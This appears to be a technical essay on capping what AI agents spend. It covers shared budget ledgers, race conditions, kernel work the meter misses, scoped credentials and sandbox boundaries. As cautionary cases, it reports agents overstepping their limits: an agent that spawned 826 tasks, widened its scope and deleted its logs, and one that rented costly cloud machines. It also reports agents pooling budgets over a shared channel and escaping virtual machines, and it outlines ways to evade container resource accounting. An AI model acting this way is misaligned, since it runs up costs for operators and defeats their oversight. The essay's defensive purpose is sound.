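In *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) argues that every service that charges by use should cut customers off at a set amount unless they choose otherwise. Coding agents make it easy for inexperienced people to start programs that use paid services, and a spending alert doesn't help a customer who is asleep. He proposes a clearly worded checkbox for customers who want to remove the cap and accept the charges.

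The usual objection to a hard limit is that it can take down a live service that is merely popular. Willison expects that most businesses and individuals would still prefer errors to an unexpected bill of more than $10,000. He gives no evidence, and the claim is more convincing for a personal project than for a shop in its busiest week. AWS similarly designed its own limits for experiments and recommends them for live services only where a brief pause is acceptable. The pause may be longer with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose limits last until the end of the month unless someone raises them.

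But the objection applies mainly to limits that cover too much. If the repair agents have their own project and limit, a runaway repair can't shut down the company's customer support assistant. The default also matters most for people who never look at the settings, and they are the least likely to be running a service that can't tolerate errors.

An operator can also make the account limit unlikely to interrupt normal work. At the example prices, a repair's 28 calls cost at most $3.53, so a limit of $4 per repair is enough. If the harness enforces that limit by reservation and accepts at most 100 repairs a day, a 31-day month costs at most $12,400. An account limit of $13,000 would then stop the service only if an assumption behind the reservations failed or something spent money outside the harness, and the operator would want the service to stop in either case.

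## Turning per-call limits into a bound on the total

A limit on each model call, however small, bounds a task's total only if there is also a limit on the number of calls. If a call can use at most *C* tokens and a task makes at most *N* calls, the total is at most *N* × *C* tokens.

This mistake cost a financial-services company $50,000. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, attributes the case to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultants. The company used an accounting agent to find and correct anomalies in a ledger. The agent came across a corrupted entry, and the tool it called to format the entry failed. It kept trying to fix the problem and made more than 15,000 calls to paid services in under an hour. Nobody had attacked it. Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, reported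 the same cost.

The calls averaged about $3.33 each, so a limit of $5 per call might not have stopped any of them. A total budget of $100 would have stopped the agent after about 30 calls, which took it roughly seven seconds. No one could have responded to an alert in that time. Churchill recommends checking a total budget and a rate limit before each paid call. The total budget matters more, because a limit of 60 calls a minute would still have let the agent spend $12,000 in an hour.

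### How totals grow while every call stays within its limit

Suppose an agent's first prompt has 2,000 tokens, and each later prompt is 2,000 tokens longer than the one before because the harness resends the whole conversation. The hundredth prompt then has 200,000 tokens, and the hundred calls together take in

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10,100,000

input tokens. Every call passes a limit of 200,000 input tokens. The conversation is only 200,000 tokens long, but the model has processed it about fifty times over. With twice as many calls, the total would be about four times as large, if the model's context window had room for the longer prompts. A harness that shortens the conversation whenever it reaches 50,000 tokens keeps the hundred calls under five million, but the total still rises with every call.

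Agents that wait for something can add many such calls without doing any work. *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, a September 2026 post by the software company Relux Works, examines 3,808 sessions with OpenAI's coding agent. Only 52 used a feature called goal mode, but they took in half of all the input tokens. In goal mode, the harness restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn, and a waiting agent has to keep checking on whatever it is waiting for. Each check resends a context of hundreds of thousands of tokens. When an agent is waiting for a test suite, for example, the harness can avoid these checks by calling the model only when the tests finish.

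Sub-agents multiply the total in a different way. If every agent may start *b* sub-agents, and the nesting goes *d* levels below the main agent, there can be 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *bᵈ* agents. With four sub-agents per agent and 100,000 tokens for each agent, the totals are:

| Levels below the main agent | Agents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 21 | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 85 | 8.5 million |
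| 4 | 341 | 34.1 million |

No agent in the table exceeds its own limits, but the repair service's limit on direct sub-agents doesn't bound the total. Limiting how many agents run at the same time doesn't bound it either, since each agent that finishes makes room for another.

The largest reported case of this kind comes from an article on a small news site and is hard to verify. According to *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026), a user asked an early test version of Codex on 10 July to check the interface of one part of a product. The agent started 826 child tasks, switched to a more capable model and moved on to login systems, security audits and release work. The user had no spending limits or alerts, and the estimated cost was $78,000.

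The agent also deleted most of its logs, so the details are uncertain, and some of the numbers are hard to reconcile. One group of 104 tasks recorded 147.9 billion tokens, which would have cost about $444,000 at $3 per million. The counters may include stored input, which costs less, or count the same tokens more than once.

If the estimate is right, the average task cost about $94, and a limit of $100 per task would have allowed $82,600 across the 826 tasks. Cross blames the lack of any limit on nesting or on the number of steps. A nesting limit would have helped only if the tasks were nested, because an agent that starts all 826 itself never goes deeper than one level.

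A rate limit also doesn't bound the total. At 10,000 tokens a minute, an agent that runs all day can use 14.4 million tokens, enough for fourteen repairs. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days before the team received a bill for $47,000. That is about $3 a minute, which a rate limit meant to catch sudden bursts could easily have allowed.

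Adding a deadline to a rate limit caps total use only for the agents that share that limit. If a main agent and its four sub-agents may each use 10,000 tokens a minute, together they can use 1.5 million in 30 minutes, rather than the 300,000 that a single shared limit would allow.

An operator could cap the number of agents, the calls per agent and the tokens per call. The product of these limits is a valid bound on the total, but it is usually far too large to be useful. With 21 agents, 30 calls each and 200,000 tokens per call, a repair could use 126 million tokens, which is 126 times its budget of one million. To meet that budget by lowering only the per-call limit, the operator would have to limit each call to 1,587 tokens, less than a third of the length of the first prompt.

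The agent may not control how many calls it makes. Security researchers have studied tools that stretch a task over many calls, each within the per-call limit.

### Recorded overruns

*Token Budgets*, Khan's paper on reserving the cost of each call, catalogues 63 confirmed overruns from 21 open-source projects, dating from 2023 to April 2026. Users described each one in a public report on GitHub. Khan adds 47 entries that are not confirmed overruns. In 28 of these, a project's maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken. Another 14 are requests for such a control, and the remaining five are borderline.

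He sorted all 110 entries by cause:

| Cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 |
| Growing contexts | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| No budget control | 12 |
| Fan-out to sub-agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

Retry loops, growing contexts and fan-out account for nearly half of the entries, and all three involve many calls or calls that keep growing. The counts are rough, since a second person who sorted the entries independently agreed with Khan only moderately (a score of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

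The catalogue shows that different teams keep running into the same problems, but it doesn't show how often agents overrun their budgets, because Khan chose projects that already had a budget setting or a report of runaway costs, then searched for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". As a check, he looked at 20 popular agent projects that weren't selected for cost problems and found similar reports in 12. That check is weaker than the main catalogue because only one person classified the reports, often from little more than a title and a first comment.

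Khan also found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it, probably because of where he looked, since people rarely file bug reports about overruns that were prevented. The losses he catalogued are also much smaller than the ones that make the news. One user of Anthropic's coding agent spent $235 in four days, and the largest loss was about $2,150.

### One ledger for the whole task

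To bound the total directly, the operator can keep a single ledger for the task and require every agent to draw on it. At every moment, the ledger satisfies

used + set aside + available = *B*,

where *B* is the task's budget. Delegating work to a sub-agent moves tokens from "available" to "set aside", and a finished call moves them to "used". When a sub-agent finishes, whatever it didn't use becomes available again. No operation increases the sum, so the total stays within *B* regardless of how many agents or calls there are, provided no call uses more than the ledger set aside for it.

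The simplest way to share the budget is to split it. Suppose the repair service gives its main agent 500,000 tokens and each of the four sub-agents 100,000, and keeps 100,000 in reserve. A sub-agent that finishes after using 60,000 tokens returns 40,000, which the harness can give to another. If a sub-agent starts sub-agents of its own, their tokens must come out of its 100,000.

New agents then split the existing budget instead of adding to it. Divided equally among 85 agents, a million tokens is about 11,765 each, enough for one call but not two. The operator can also apply the limit on sub-agents to the whole repair. If every new agent, at any level, uses one of the four places, the repair never has more than five agents, including the first.

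Ye and Tan suggest equal shares when the difficulty of the subtasks is unknown, and shares proportional to expected difficulty when it can be estimated. Agents can also request amounts, with a cap on each request. Ye and Tan recommend reserving 10–15% of the total for coordination and surprises.

Elapsed time doesn't divide this way, because four sub-agents that work in parallel for ten minutes take ten minutes, not forty. Their processor time does add up, so the ledger should include it.

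#### Charging every ancestor

Fixed shares can leave one sub-agent short of tokens while another has some left over. The alternative is to count each agent's usage against that agent and all its ancestors. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent runtime that does this by treating each agent as a process with a parent, much as an operating system does. If a sub-agent's sub-agent uses 20,000 tokens, the counts for that agent, its parent and the main agent each rise by 20,000.

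The sub-agents' limits can then add up to more than the budget, as the memory limits of nested control groups can. Suppose the repair has a budget of a million tokens, and each of its four sub-agents may use up to 400,000. Three of them have used 300,000 each and the main agent has used 80,000, for a total of 980,000. If the fourth sub-agent now requests its first 30,000, the ledger rejects the request because it would exceed the main agent's limit. This keeps the total within the budget, but leaves at most 20,000 tokens for the fourth sub-agent. Operators who need to guarantee every sub-agent a minimum should split the budget instead.

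Zhang distinguishes between checking whether an operation would fit the budget and reserving the resources for it. A check sets nothing aside, so another agent may use the same tokens a moment later. If the runtime crashes during an operation and it's unclear whether the operation went ahead, the runtime counts the full reservation as used unless it has a better measurement. It releases the reservation only when it can confirm that the operation never started.

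Copying an agent could also increase the total budget. Agent libOS can save an agent's state and start copies from it later. If the original had 400,000 unused tokens and each copy kept that amount, ten copies would have four million. The runtime prevents this by reserving the saved budget again from what the current parent has left.

The ledger in Agent libOS, however, reserves tokens, not money, for each logical call, meaning one request from the agent's point of view. If the connection fails, the runtime may send the request several times, and it records these attempts within the same call. Zhang therefore warns that the ledger doesn't count actual requests or what the provider bills. Since retries can multiply, an operator who needs to limit spending should make a separate reservation for each attempt.

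#### No automatic refill

A ledger that refills automatically doesn't bound the total. If it adds a million tokens whenever the balance reaches zero, a repair has no budget. A daily reset is only a rate limit, because the total still grows with each day the repair runs.

Some budget refills are easy to miss. If the service restarts a failed repair with a fresh budget of a million tokens, and the operator allows three attempts, the repair can use three million. A per-turn limit on an agent has the same weakness in Codex's goal mode, where the next turn begins 0.03 seconds later. The ledger should therefore be tied to the client's request and stay open across restarts.

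An agent may still have a good reason to need more tokens than its task's budget allows. The extra tokens should then come from a larger budget outside the task, such as the day's allowance for all repairs, which still limits the total.

### When agents spend at the same time

Even a shared ledger can let agents overspend if several use it at once. Suppose ten agents share a balance of $1, and each wants to make a call that costs $0.40. All ten check the balance before any of them has paid, see that it covers the call, and send it. Together they spend $4. If the harness had run the agents one after another, it would have refused the third call. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which operations happen.

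To prevent the race, the ledger has to handle each reservation atomically, checking and reducing the balance in a single step that no other agent can interrupt. The first reservation reduces the balance to $0.60 and the second to $0.20, and the ledger refuses the other eight. The two admitted calls can still run at the same time, because only the updates to the ledger have to happen one at a time.

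Inside one program, a lock can make the step atomic by letting only one agent at a time use the balance. When agents run on several machines, a shared database can make it atomic with one instruction that subtracts $0.40 only if the balance is at least $0.40. The race returns if the program reads the balance and writes the new one in separate instructions.

#### Khan's delegation test

Khan reproduced the race with three sub-agents that each called Claude Haiku 4.5 once, at the same time. He compared an ordinary shared counter with four versions that reserved the cost in advance, two by locking a shared balance and two by splitting it. He ran each version 30 times. The amounts in the table are in thousandths of a cent.

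| Version | Limit | Calls made per run | Average spent | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

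Each call used 23 units, except in the locked Rust version, which had a much shorter prompt. The unlocked counter checked the balance before each call and recorded the usage afterwards, so the full 60 units appeared available to all three sub-agents, which together used 69.

The other versions stayed within the limit, but at a limit of 60 units they made fewer calls than the budget could have covered. Each call needed a reservation of 31 units, so the locked counters allowed only one, although two calls would have cost 46 units in Python. Splitting the budget equally gave each sub-agent 20 units, too few for any call. For a small budget and several sub-agents, a shared, locked balance is therefore better than equal shares.

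The 30 runs of each version again provide little more evidence than one run, because the model's outputs were nearly identical. He also wrote the faulty counter himself to match a pattern from the catalogue. The test shows that the race happens and that reservation prevents it, but not how often it occurs in real services.

In Khan's tests with other limits, the unlocked counter went over only when the three calls together used more than the limit. With a limit of 100 units, it worked correctly. A developer who tests such a counter with a large budget will therefore see nothing wrong, and the fault will appear only when the budget is nearly used up.

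Python and Rust did equally well when the programmer used the lock correctly. When Khan wrote three versions of the mistake using his budget type, the Rust compiler rejected all three. That helps few existing projects, since none of the 21 in his catalogue is written in Rust. His split budgets also work only within one program, so they can't coordinate agents on different machines.

A gateway offers similar protection in any programming language. If only the gateway holds the provider's credentials, and it atomically reserves budget for each request, a developer who adds a new sub-agent can't accidentally leave out the check.

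### Testing Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan combine many of these ideas in an "agent contract", which states what an agent should produce, which tools it may use, how much of each resource it may consume, how long it may run and when it must stop. An agent can issue contracts to sub-agents, but the resources it grants them must come out of its own allowance.

They compared eight toolkits for building agents. All could limit rounds and time, but none could divide a parent's budget among sub-agents in this way. The comparison didn't include Docker's agent harness or Anthropic's hosted sessions, which both let several agents draw on one budget.

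The paper's best-known result is a 90% saving in tokens. One agent wrote code for 70 programming problems, and another tested it and asked for revisions. Ye and Tan ran every problem with and without a contract:

| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | None | 50,000 |
| Most rounds of revision | 6 | 3 |
| Prompts stated the budget and its use so far | No | Yes |
| Average tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
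| Average model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The contract changed several things at once, so the saving can't be credited to the token limit. The paper's figures imply that the limit never stopped a run. With a contract, the variance in token use (the average squared distance from the mean) was 10.1 million. A single run that reached the 50,000-token limit would have been about 46,500 tokens above the mean. Squaring that distance and dividing by the 70 runs gives about 31 million, three times the variance of all the runs together.

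The saving must therefore have come from the other changes. Fewer rounds meant fewer calls and shorter histories to resend. But the average number of tokens per call also fell, from about 3,800 to 770, so the budget prompts may have made the agents briefer. The experiment can't separate these effects. The agents also solved fewer problems with the contracts, 37 instead of 42. Ye and Tan note that the difference is not statistically significant, but with 70 problems, the test could easily miss a real loss of that size.

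A hard limit can still help. Token use without a contract had a standard deviation of about 73,000, so some runs must have used far more than the average. A limit of 50,000 would have stopped those runs even if the agents had ignored every prompt. The experiment doesn't measure how many tokens that would have saved.

The other prominent result is "zero conservation violations" in 50 trials of a research pipeline. Three agents, a researcher, an analyst and a report writer, shared 100,000 tokens, and in every trial their allocations added up to no more than that. But the paper defines conservation in terms of consumption, and in one trial an agent with an allocation of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software halted it.

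This trial doesn't count as a violation, because the allocations still added up correctly. The pipeline may also have stayed under 100,000 tokens if the other agents used less than their shares. But that agent exceeded its limit by 40%, and even the largest reserve that Ye and Tan recommend, 15% of the total, would have been 1,000 tokens too small to cover the excess.

Ye and Tan explain that this can happen because their software counts a call's tokens only after the response arrives. They describe this as a basic limitation, although reservation largely avoids it. Without reservations, the possible overrun grows with the number of agents. If the largest call uses *C* tokens, *n* agents with separate allocations can together exceed the total by almost *nC*. For 85 agents and calls of 20,000 tokens, that is almost 1.7 million tokens over budget.

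Agent Contracts can do better than it did in that trial. Khan tested it, his own tool and a locked Python counter with a limit of two cents, and all three stayed within the limit. For Agent Contracts, he used a function that refuses a call in advance if the budget can't cover it. The function checks only the calls that go through it, so a harness that uses Agent Contracts has to apply it to every call by every agent.

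## Finding resource use that the meter does not count

A ledger limits only the use charged to it. If a repair has a budget of *B* and also causes uncharged use *U*, its real use can reach *B* + *U*. Uncharged use can arise on the operator's own machine, in an account elsewhere, or after the task has ended.

### Work the kernel does for a program

A control group covers every process that a task starts, but a program can also cause work in processes it didn't start. For example, kernel threads write cached data to disk, system services record log messages, and the container engine handles a container's input and output, all in other control groups. When the kernel responds to an interrupt, such as the arrival of a network packet, it may not count the time toward any group.

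In *Houdini's Escape* (2019), Gao, Gu and colleagues measured how much of this work an unprivileged container could cause. On a 36-core server, a container limited to a tenth of one core kept about 19 cores busy, 192 times what the kernel charged to it. Limiting the container to 50 processes only reduced the factor to 144. Other containers lost about 85% of their processor performance on this server and about 95% on a smaller machine.

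If a repair did this for 30 minutes, its control group would show three core-minutes while the machine used about 570, so a program that stops the repair at 60 core-minutes would never act. The factor of about 200 is so high partly because the limits were tiny. A container allowed two cores would have to use 400 to reach that factor, and the machine has only 36, but the container could still use all 36.

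The other gaps were smaller. A container charged for one core caused about two more cores of uncharged work through the container engine. On the server, one container cut another's sequential write speed to 13% of normal, while the first container's recorded disk use stayed at zero. On the smaller machine, log messages queued up faster than the disk could store them, and the system kept writing them long after the container stopped producing them.

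#### What has changed since 2019

Those tests used Linux 4.15 and 4.20, and kernel developers have since closed some of the gaps. The current version of control groups can charge delayed disk writes to the group that caused them, but Heo lists only five file systems that support this. On any other file system, the charge goes to the root group. If several groups write to the same file at once, much of the charge can go to the wrong group.

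Christie's kernel patch *vhost* (2023) made the threads that serve a virtual machine's devices inherit the limits of the process that owns the device. Gao writes in *Securing Containers in Multi Tenant Environment via Augmenting Linux Control Groups* that developers of container software have fixed several reported vulnerabilities.

The 200-fold figure came from helper programs that the kernel starts. One of their jobs is to process crash reports. Brauner (2025), in *coredump*, added a way to send these reports to a service that is already running, and an operator can give that service a control group with its own limit. But the administrator has to switch this on, and it still doesn't charge the work to the task that crashed.

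Interrupt time remains hard to account for. Zhou (2022), in *sched/psi*, enabled Linux to report how much time each group loses to interrupts, but the kernel assigns that time to whichever group was running, which may not have caused the interrupt. Shao (2025), in *sched*, described a container whose reported processor use stayed at about 55% even though it had no capacity left, because the kernel left out interrupt time. Shao proposed a patch to count it.

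A container running in its own small virtual machine can still use resources that the meter doesn't count, because the host does work for the virtual machine. In *Attacks are Forwarded*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2023) exploited this work to slow other containers' disk access by up to 93.4% and reduce their processor performance by up to 75%. In *Enjoy the Free Lunch, Someone Paid for Us*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found memory and storage use that the host didn't count, and confirmed it on the AWS, Azure and Alibaba clouds. According to their billing model, a customer could exploit this to pay about 42% of the proper price.

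#### Measuring the whole machine

Charging every piece of work to the task that caused it would slow the kernel, and some work has no obvious owner. If one container triggers a write of another's data, charging either is unfair. Gao and colleagues suggest limiting how often a container may request such operations.

The operator can also compare the machine's total processor use with the sum for all tasks. If the ledgers for eight repairs on a 24-core machine add up to nine cores and the machine's total is 15, six cores of work are missing from the ledgers. Some of that is ordinary system activity, so the operator needs a figure from a normal day for comparison.

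*SchedBlame* (2026) describes a more precise tool that runs on unmodified kernels. While a control group waits for a core, the tool measures how much processor time each other group uses. The kernel's own threads belong to the root group, so heavy use by that group would be a warning sign. The measurement would not identify which task caused the work.

Even when the accounting fails, the machine's size limits how much compute can be used on it, though not on other machines. Twenty-four cores can supply at most 720 core-minutes in half an hour, however badly the kernel divides that time among tasks.

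### Credentials for other accounts

On 9 May 2026, an AI agent asked to join DN42, a hobby network whose members practise running internet infrastructure. Lan Tian, a member, documented the case in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). The agent wrote that its user wanted an index of the network and had given it a key to an AWS account, which would expire the following week.

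The agent decided that the scan needed five large rented machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and other services. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent then applied its set-up template repeatedly, which duplicated everything. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have run the scan.

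A container limit would not have prevented that bill, because an agent restricted to two cores and 4 GB of memory could still easily have sent the few short network requests needed to rent 240 virtual processors. A token budget wouldn't have helped much either, because the expensive part of the job used no tokens.

InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 for one day. Attackers had taken access keys from one of its machines and used them to call Claude models through AWS. The agency's application needed only Haiku, the smallest of these models, but the keys gave access to every model.

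Several controls would have reduced these losses:

- **A separate account for each agent workload.** The operator can then block large machines or unused models without affecting anything else.
- **Credentials that allow only what the task needs.** An agent that can't rent machines can't run up a bill for them.
- **Short-lived credentials.** At $6,531 a day, a key that lasts a week exposes the operator to about $45,700, and one that lasts an hour to about $270.
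- **Monitoring of actions instead of costs.** AWS records the rental of a machine within minutes, but the cost can take up to 24 hours to appear.

InfoQ seems too optimistic in concluding that controls that have existed for years would have reduced both incidents to blocked requests. Blocking large machines doesn't stop an agent from renting hundreds of small ones, so the account also needs a quota on the number of machines. Restricting a stolen key to Haiku would make each call cheaper but wouldn't limit the number of calls. Key expiry doesn't shut down machines that the agent has already rented.

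The event log by itself only alerts the operator. To enforce a hard limit, the operator can have a program outside the agent's control withdraw the credential and shut down the machines when the log shows an unexpected rental. AWS's new project spending limits would add another safeguard, but AWS released them four months after the scan.

### Work handed to other services

Even without cloud credentials, an agent can use other people's computers through ordinary tools. Many software projects have a service that runs their tests whenever someone uploads a change. Suppose the repair agent is allowed to upload changes, and each upload starts ten minutes of tests on six two-core machines. Ten uploads use 6 × 2 × 10 × 10 = 1,200 core-minutes, which is 20 times the repair's allowance, and the operator's control group records none of it.

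The repair service doesn't need this permission, because its job is to return a patch. The client can decide when to run the full tests. If an agent does need such a service, the harness can reserve a fixed amount from the task's ledger for each upload, based on the longest run the service allows.

Tools that call their own models need similar treatment. The harness may count one call to a code-search tool while the tool sends 50 requests to a model on its owner's account. The operator should obtain a maximum price per tool call and reserve that amount. If the tool's owner can't state a maximum, the operator can limit the number of calls but can't calculate what they will cost.

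An agent that acts under the client's login can use the client's model subscription or test allowance while the operator's own bill stays within its limit. The agent should therefore have its own identity and quota.

Authority can also pass from one agent to another. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes an analysis of an attack on Cline, a coding assistant, in which the compromised assistant gave a separate agent the authority it had received from its user. The original ledger has no entry for such an agent, so its resource use isn't counted. Requiring every new agent to obtain its credentials from the gateway prevents this, provided that existing agents can't share their own.

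### Work that outlives the task

Killing a control group stops every process inside it, but the agent may have arranged for work to run elsewhere or later. For example, it can set a system scheduler to run a test every night. The scheduler starts that test from its own control group, so the kill doesn't remove the job. A rented machine or a request in a remote queue also survives.

Linux makes the local part easy to check. Heo describes a "populated" field in each group's cgroup.events file, which is 1 while the group or any group below it contains a live process and 0 otherwise. The kernel can notify another program when this value changes. The operator should wait for 0 before closing the task's ledger, and should block the task's access to schedulers or delete its scheduled jobs.

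The ledger should record remote work as soon as it begins. The harness can label each rented machine or queued job with the task's number and set an expiry time that the remote service enforces. The ledger should keep the reservation open until that service confirms the work has ended, because an unanswered request to delete a machine may have failed.

A small machine left running after a task can cost more than the task itself. At ten cents an hour, it costs about $73 a month, or 18 times the $4 limit for a whole repair. Searching for running machines can miss some spending, because AWS says an unexplained charge may come from another account or from something the customer has already deleted. The operator therefore needs a record of what each task created as well as a list of what exists now.

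### Runs that pool their budgets

If *m* runs each have a budget of *B* and can exchange results, one job can use *m* × *B*. A hundred repairs, each limited to one million tokens, could use 100 million tokens on the same problem, and every ledger would show a run within its limit. The limit of four sub-agents wouldn't apply, because none of these runs started another.

Pooling also gets around limits on time and context. A run that reaches 30 minutes can leave its notes for the next run, which continues the work with a new time limit. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that in 2026, agents in OpenAI's training and evaluation infrastructure shared a channel and divided work between them.

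A channel can be any place where one run can write and another can read. In the repair service, that might be a shared package cache, a test database or the project's issue tracker. The operator can give each repair a fresh copy of the repository, make shared caches read-only and delete temporary files when the repair ends. Some sharing may be worth keeping, since downloading the same packages for every repair wastes time and bandwidth.

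Runs that must share something also need a shared budget covering all runs for the same client or project. Each call should count against both this budget and the run's own million tokens. Without the shared budget, even a client who means no harm can exceed the intended total by splitting a large job into ten requests.

### A procedure for the operator

The operator should list every account the service can charge. A list made from memory may be incomplete, because a test script may contain a key that nobody remembers. The operator can instead start the service with no credentials and no network access, then add only what normal repairs fail without. The list should include the operator's own machines and accounts that belong to clients or to the owners of tools.

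The operator should cut off an AI service's access to any account it does not need, either by withdrawing the permission or by blocking the route to the account. Deleting a key from the service's instructions isn't enough if a copy remains in a file.

**Cap each account that remains.** The cap should apply outside the agent's control and cover all runs that can charge the account. For the repair service, the result might be:

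| Account | Decision | Limit | Independent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's machine | Keep | Two cores, 4 GB and 30 minutes per repair | The whole machine's use |
| Model provider | Keep, through the gateway | One million tokens per repair, $13,000 a month in total | The provider's bill |
| Cloud account that can rent machines | Remove | No access | The cloud's event log |
| Project's automatic test service | Remove | No permission to upload changes | The service's list of test runs |
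| Keys found in the repository | Make unusable | No network route except the gateway | The gateway and firewall logs |

**Comparing the ledger with an independent record can reveal uncounted use.** The ledger total should normally be higher than the provider's bill, because the harness keeps the full reservation for failed calls and the provider charges less for stored input. If the ledgers for a day's repairs add up to $180 and the bill is $230, the extra $50 suggests that some calls bypassed the gateway or that a price was wrong.

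The two records also need separate sources. The ledger's token counts and the bill both come from the provider, so comparing them can reveal missing calls but may not reveal a miscount. The gateway's own measurement of the text it relayed is a better check for miscounts.

The less often the operator compares the records, the more uncounted use can build up. A daily comparison would have revealed the DN42 scan at about the same time as the card charge did. Checking the event log every five minutes could have caught the first machines before they cost much.

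## Choosing an isolation boundary, from containers to verified kernels

A limit holds only while the task can't change the component that enforces it. A test script that gained control of the host's kernel could raise its own memory limit, reset the record of its processor time and read the provider's key from any gateway on the same machine. The isolation boundary, the mechanism that keeps a program from accessing anything outside its own environment, has to prevent this.

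The limit also has to be enforced from outside the isolation boundary. If the operator uses a control group inside a 4 GB virtual machine to limit the tests to 3.5 GB, a program that takes over that machine's kernel can remove the 3.5 GB limit but not the hypervisor's 4 GB limit. The operator can therefore use the control group to protect the harness from a careless test, but has to rely on the hypervisor's limit against hostile code.

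### Four common boundaries

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) classifies sandboxes by whether the boundary lies in a kernel shared with the host, in a language runtime, or in a separate kernel for each workload. The sandboxes built into coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex don't use a separate kernel, but hosted services such as E2B and AWS Lambda do. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox.

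Containers have the advantage of speed, but the host's kernel both isolates the service and enforces its limits, so a single kernel fault can remove both protections. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, says mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code and, as a rule of thumb, one to three bugs per thousand lines, and counts about ten critical Linux exploits a year. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, cite Copy Fail, a flaw that let programs gain extra privileges and had been in Linux for nearly a decade.

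gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program. It receives the container's system calls (requests to the kernel), handles most of them itself and makes a much narrower range of requests to the host. An attacker would normally need a fault in gVisor and then another in the part of the host's kernel that gVisor uses. Control groups on the host still limit memory and processor time. Plain computation runs at about normal speed but system calls are slower, so a test suite that opens thousands of small files suffers more than one that does arithmetic.

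A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs its own minimal Linux kernel. Firecracker, which AWS uses for Lambda, is the best-known system for running them. The operator sets the machine's memory and number of virtual processors when starting it, and can stop everything inside by ending one process on the host. The operator must trust the hypervisor, the program that provides the machine's virtual devices, and usually the host's kernel. The host's kernel also does some work for the virtual machine that resource metering can miss.

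Virtual machines can use more memory than it first appears. If each extra kernel and its supporting program take 100 MB, for example, 64 repairs need another 6.4 GB. A virtual machine also doesn't automatically return memory to the host when a program inside frees it. Running 64 repairs on a machine with 128 GB depended on their memory peaks being short and rarely coinciding. In virtual machines, 64 repairs that had each reached 4 GB once could hold 256 GB between them, even if no two peaks overlapped. The operator has to set up a way to return the memory or run about half as many repairs.

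*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) reports that capable AI agents escaped from ordinary virtual machines in 2026 tests. Operators of such agents should keep the ledger and the provider's key on a different machine from the agent's tools.

WebAssembly puts the boundary in a language runtime. The runtime gives the program a region of memory with a maximum size, checks that the program stays inside it, and can stop the program when its fuel runs out. The program starts quickly because it needs no new kernel. However, Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, note that such languages run significantly slower than ordinary machine code and require trusting the whole compiler or interpreter. A compiler bug could let a program write to the host program's memory, where the runtime keeps the fuel counter. Most test suites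 start other processes and load libraries that nobody has compiled for WebAssembly, so WebAssembly suits small tools that the operator writes.

| Boundary | Main trusted parts | Memory limit | Time limit | Main overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | Control group | Control group and an outside clock | Very little |
| gVisor | gVisor and the parts of the host's kernel it uses | Control group on the host | Control group on the host and an outside clock | Slower system calls |
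| Small virtual machine | Hypervisor, virtual devices and usually the host's kernel | Size set at the start | Number of virtual processors and an outside clock | Another kernel to start and keep in memory |
| WebAssembly | Compiler, runtime and host program | Maximum size of the program's region | Fuel or epochs | Slower code, and programs need compiling for it |

A virtual machine with two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory is a reasonable choice for the repair service. The tests get a complete Linux system, and the operator can run the harness outside it. But the operator still has to assume that the hypervisor and everything beneath it work correctly.

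### What a formal proof adds

A formal proof shows that a program meets its specification (an exact statement of what it should do) on every input, while a test checks only the inputs someone tried.

For example, a ledger that must keep a task within a token budget *B* has the specification that *used* ≤ *B* at all times. The program starts with *used* = 0, accepts a request for *r* tokens only if *used* + *r* ≤ *B*, and then adds *r* to *used* if it accepts. The specification holds at the start. If it holds before a request, it also holds afterwards, whether the program accepts or refuses. It therefore holds after any number of requests in any order.

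A proof about the real code also has to cover the computer's arithmetic. If the program stores its numbers in 32 bits, sums go back to zero at 4,294,967,296. With a budget of one million tokens and 900,000 already used, a request for 4,294,500,000 tokens produces a sum of 432,704, which passes the check. The program accepts a request more than 4,000 times the budget, and its record of past use falls by about half. Tests with ordinary requests would not reveal this. A proof assistant, the software that checks each step of a formal proof, would reject the proof until the programmer changed the check to *r* ≤ *B* − *used*, which can't overflow.

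A proof can still mislead if the specification is incomplete. A ledger that refuses every request keeps *used* ≤ *B*, so the specification also has to require that work gets done. The proof's assumptions can also be wrong. For example, a faulty memory chip could change the stored total even though the program behaved exactly as proved.

### How seL4 limits memory

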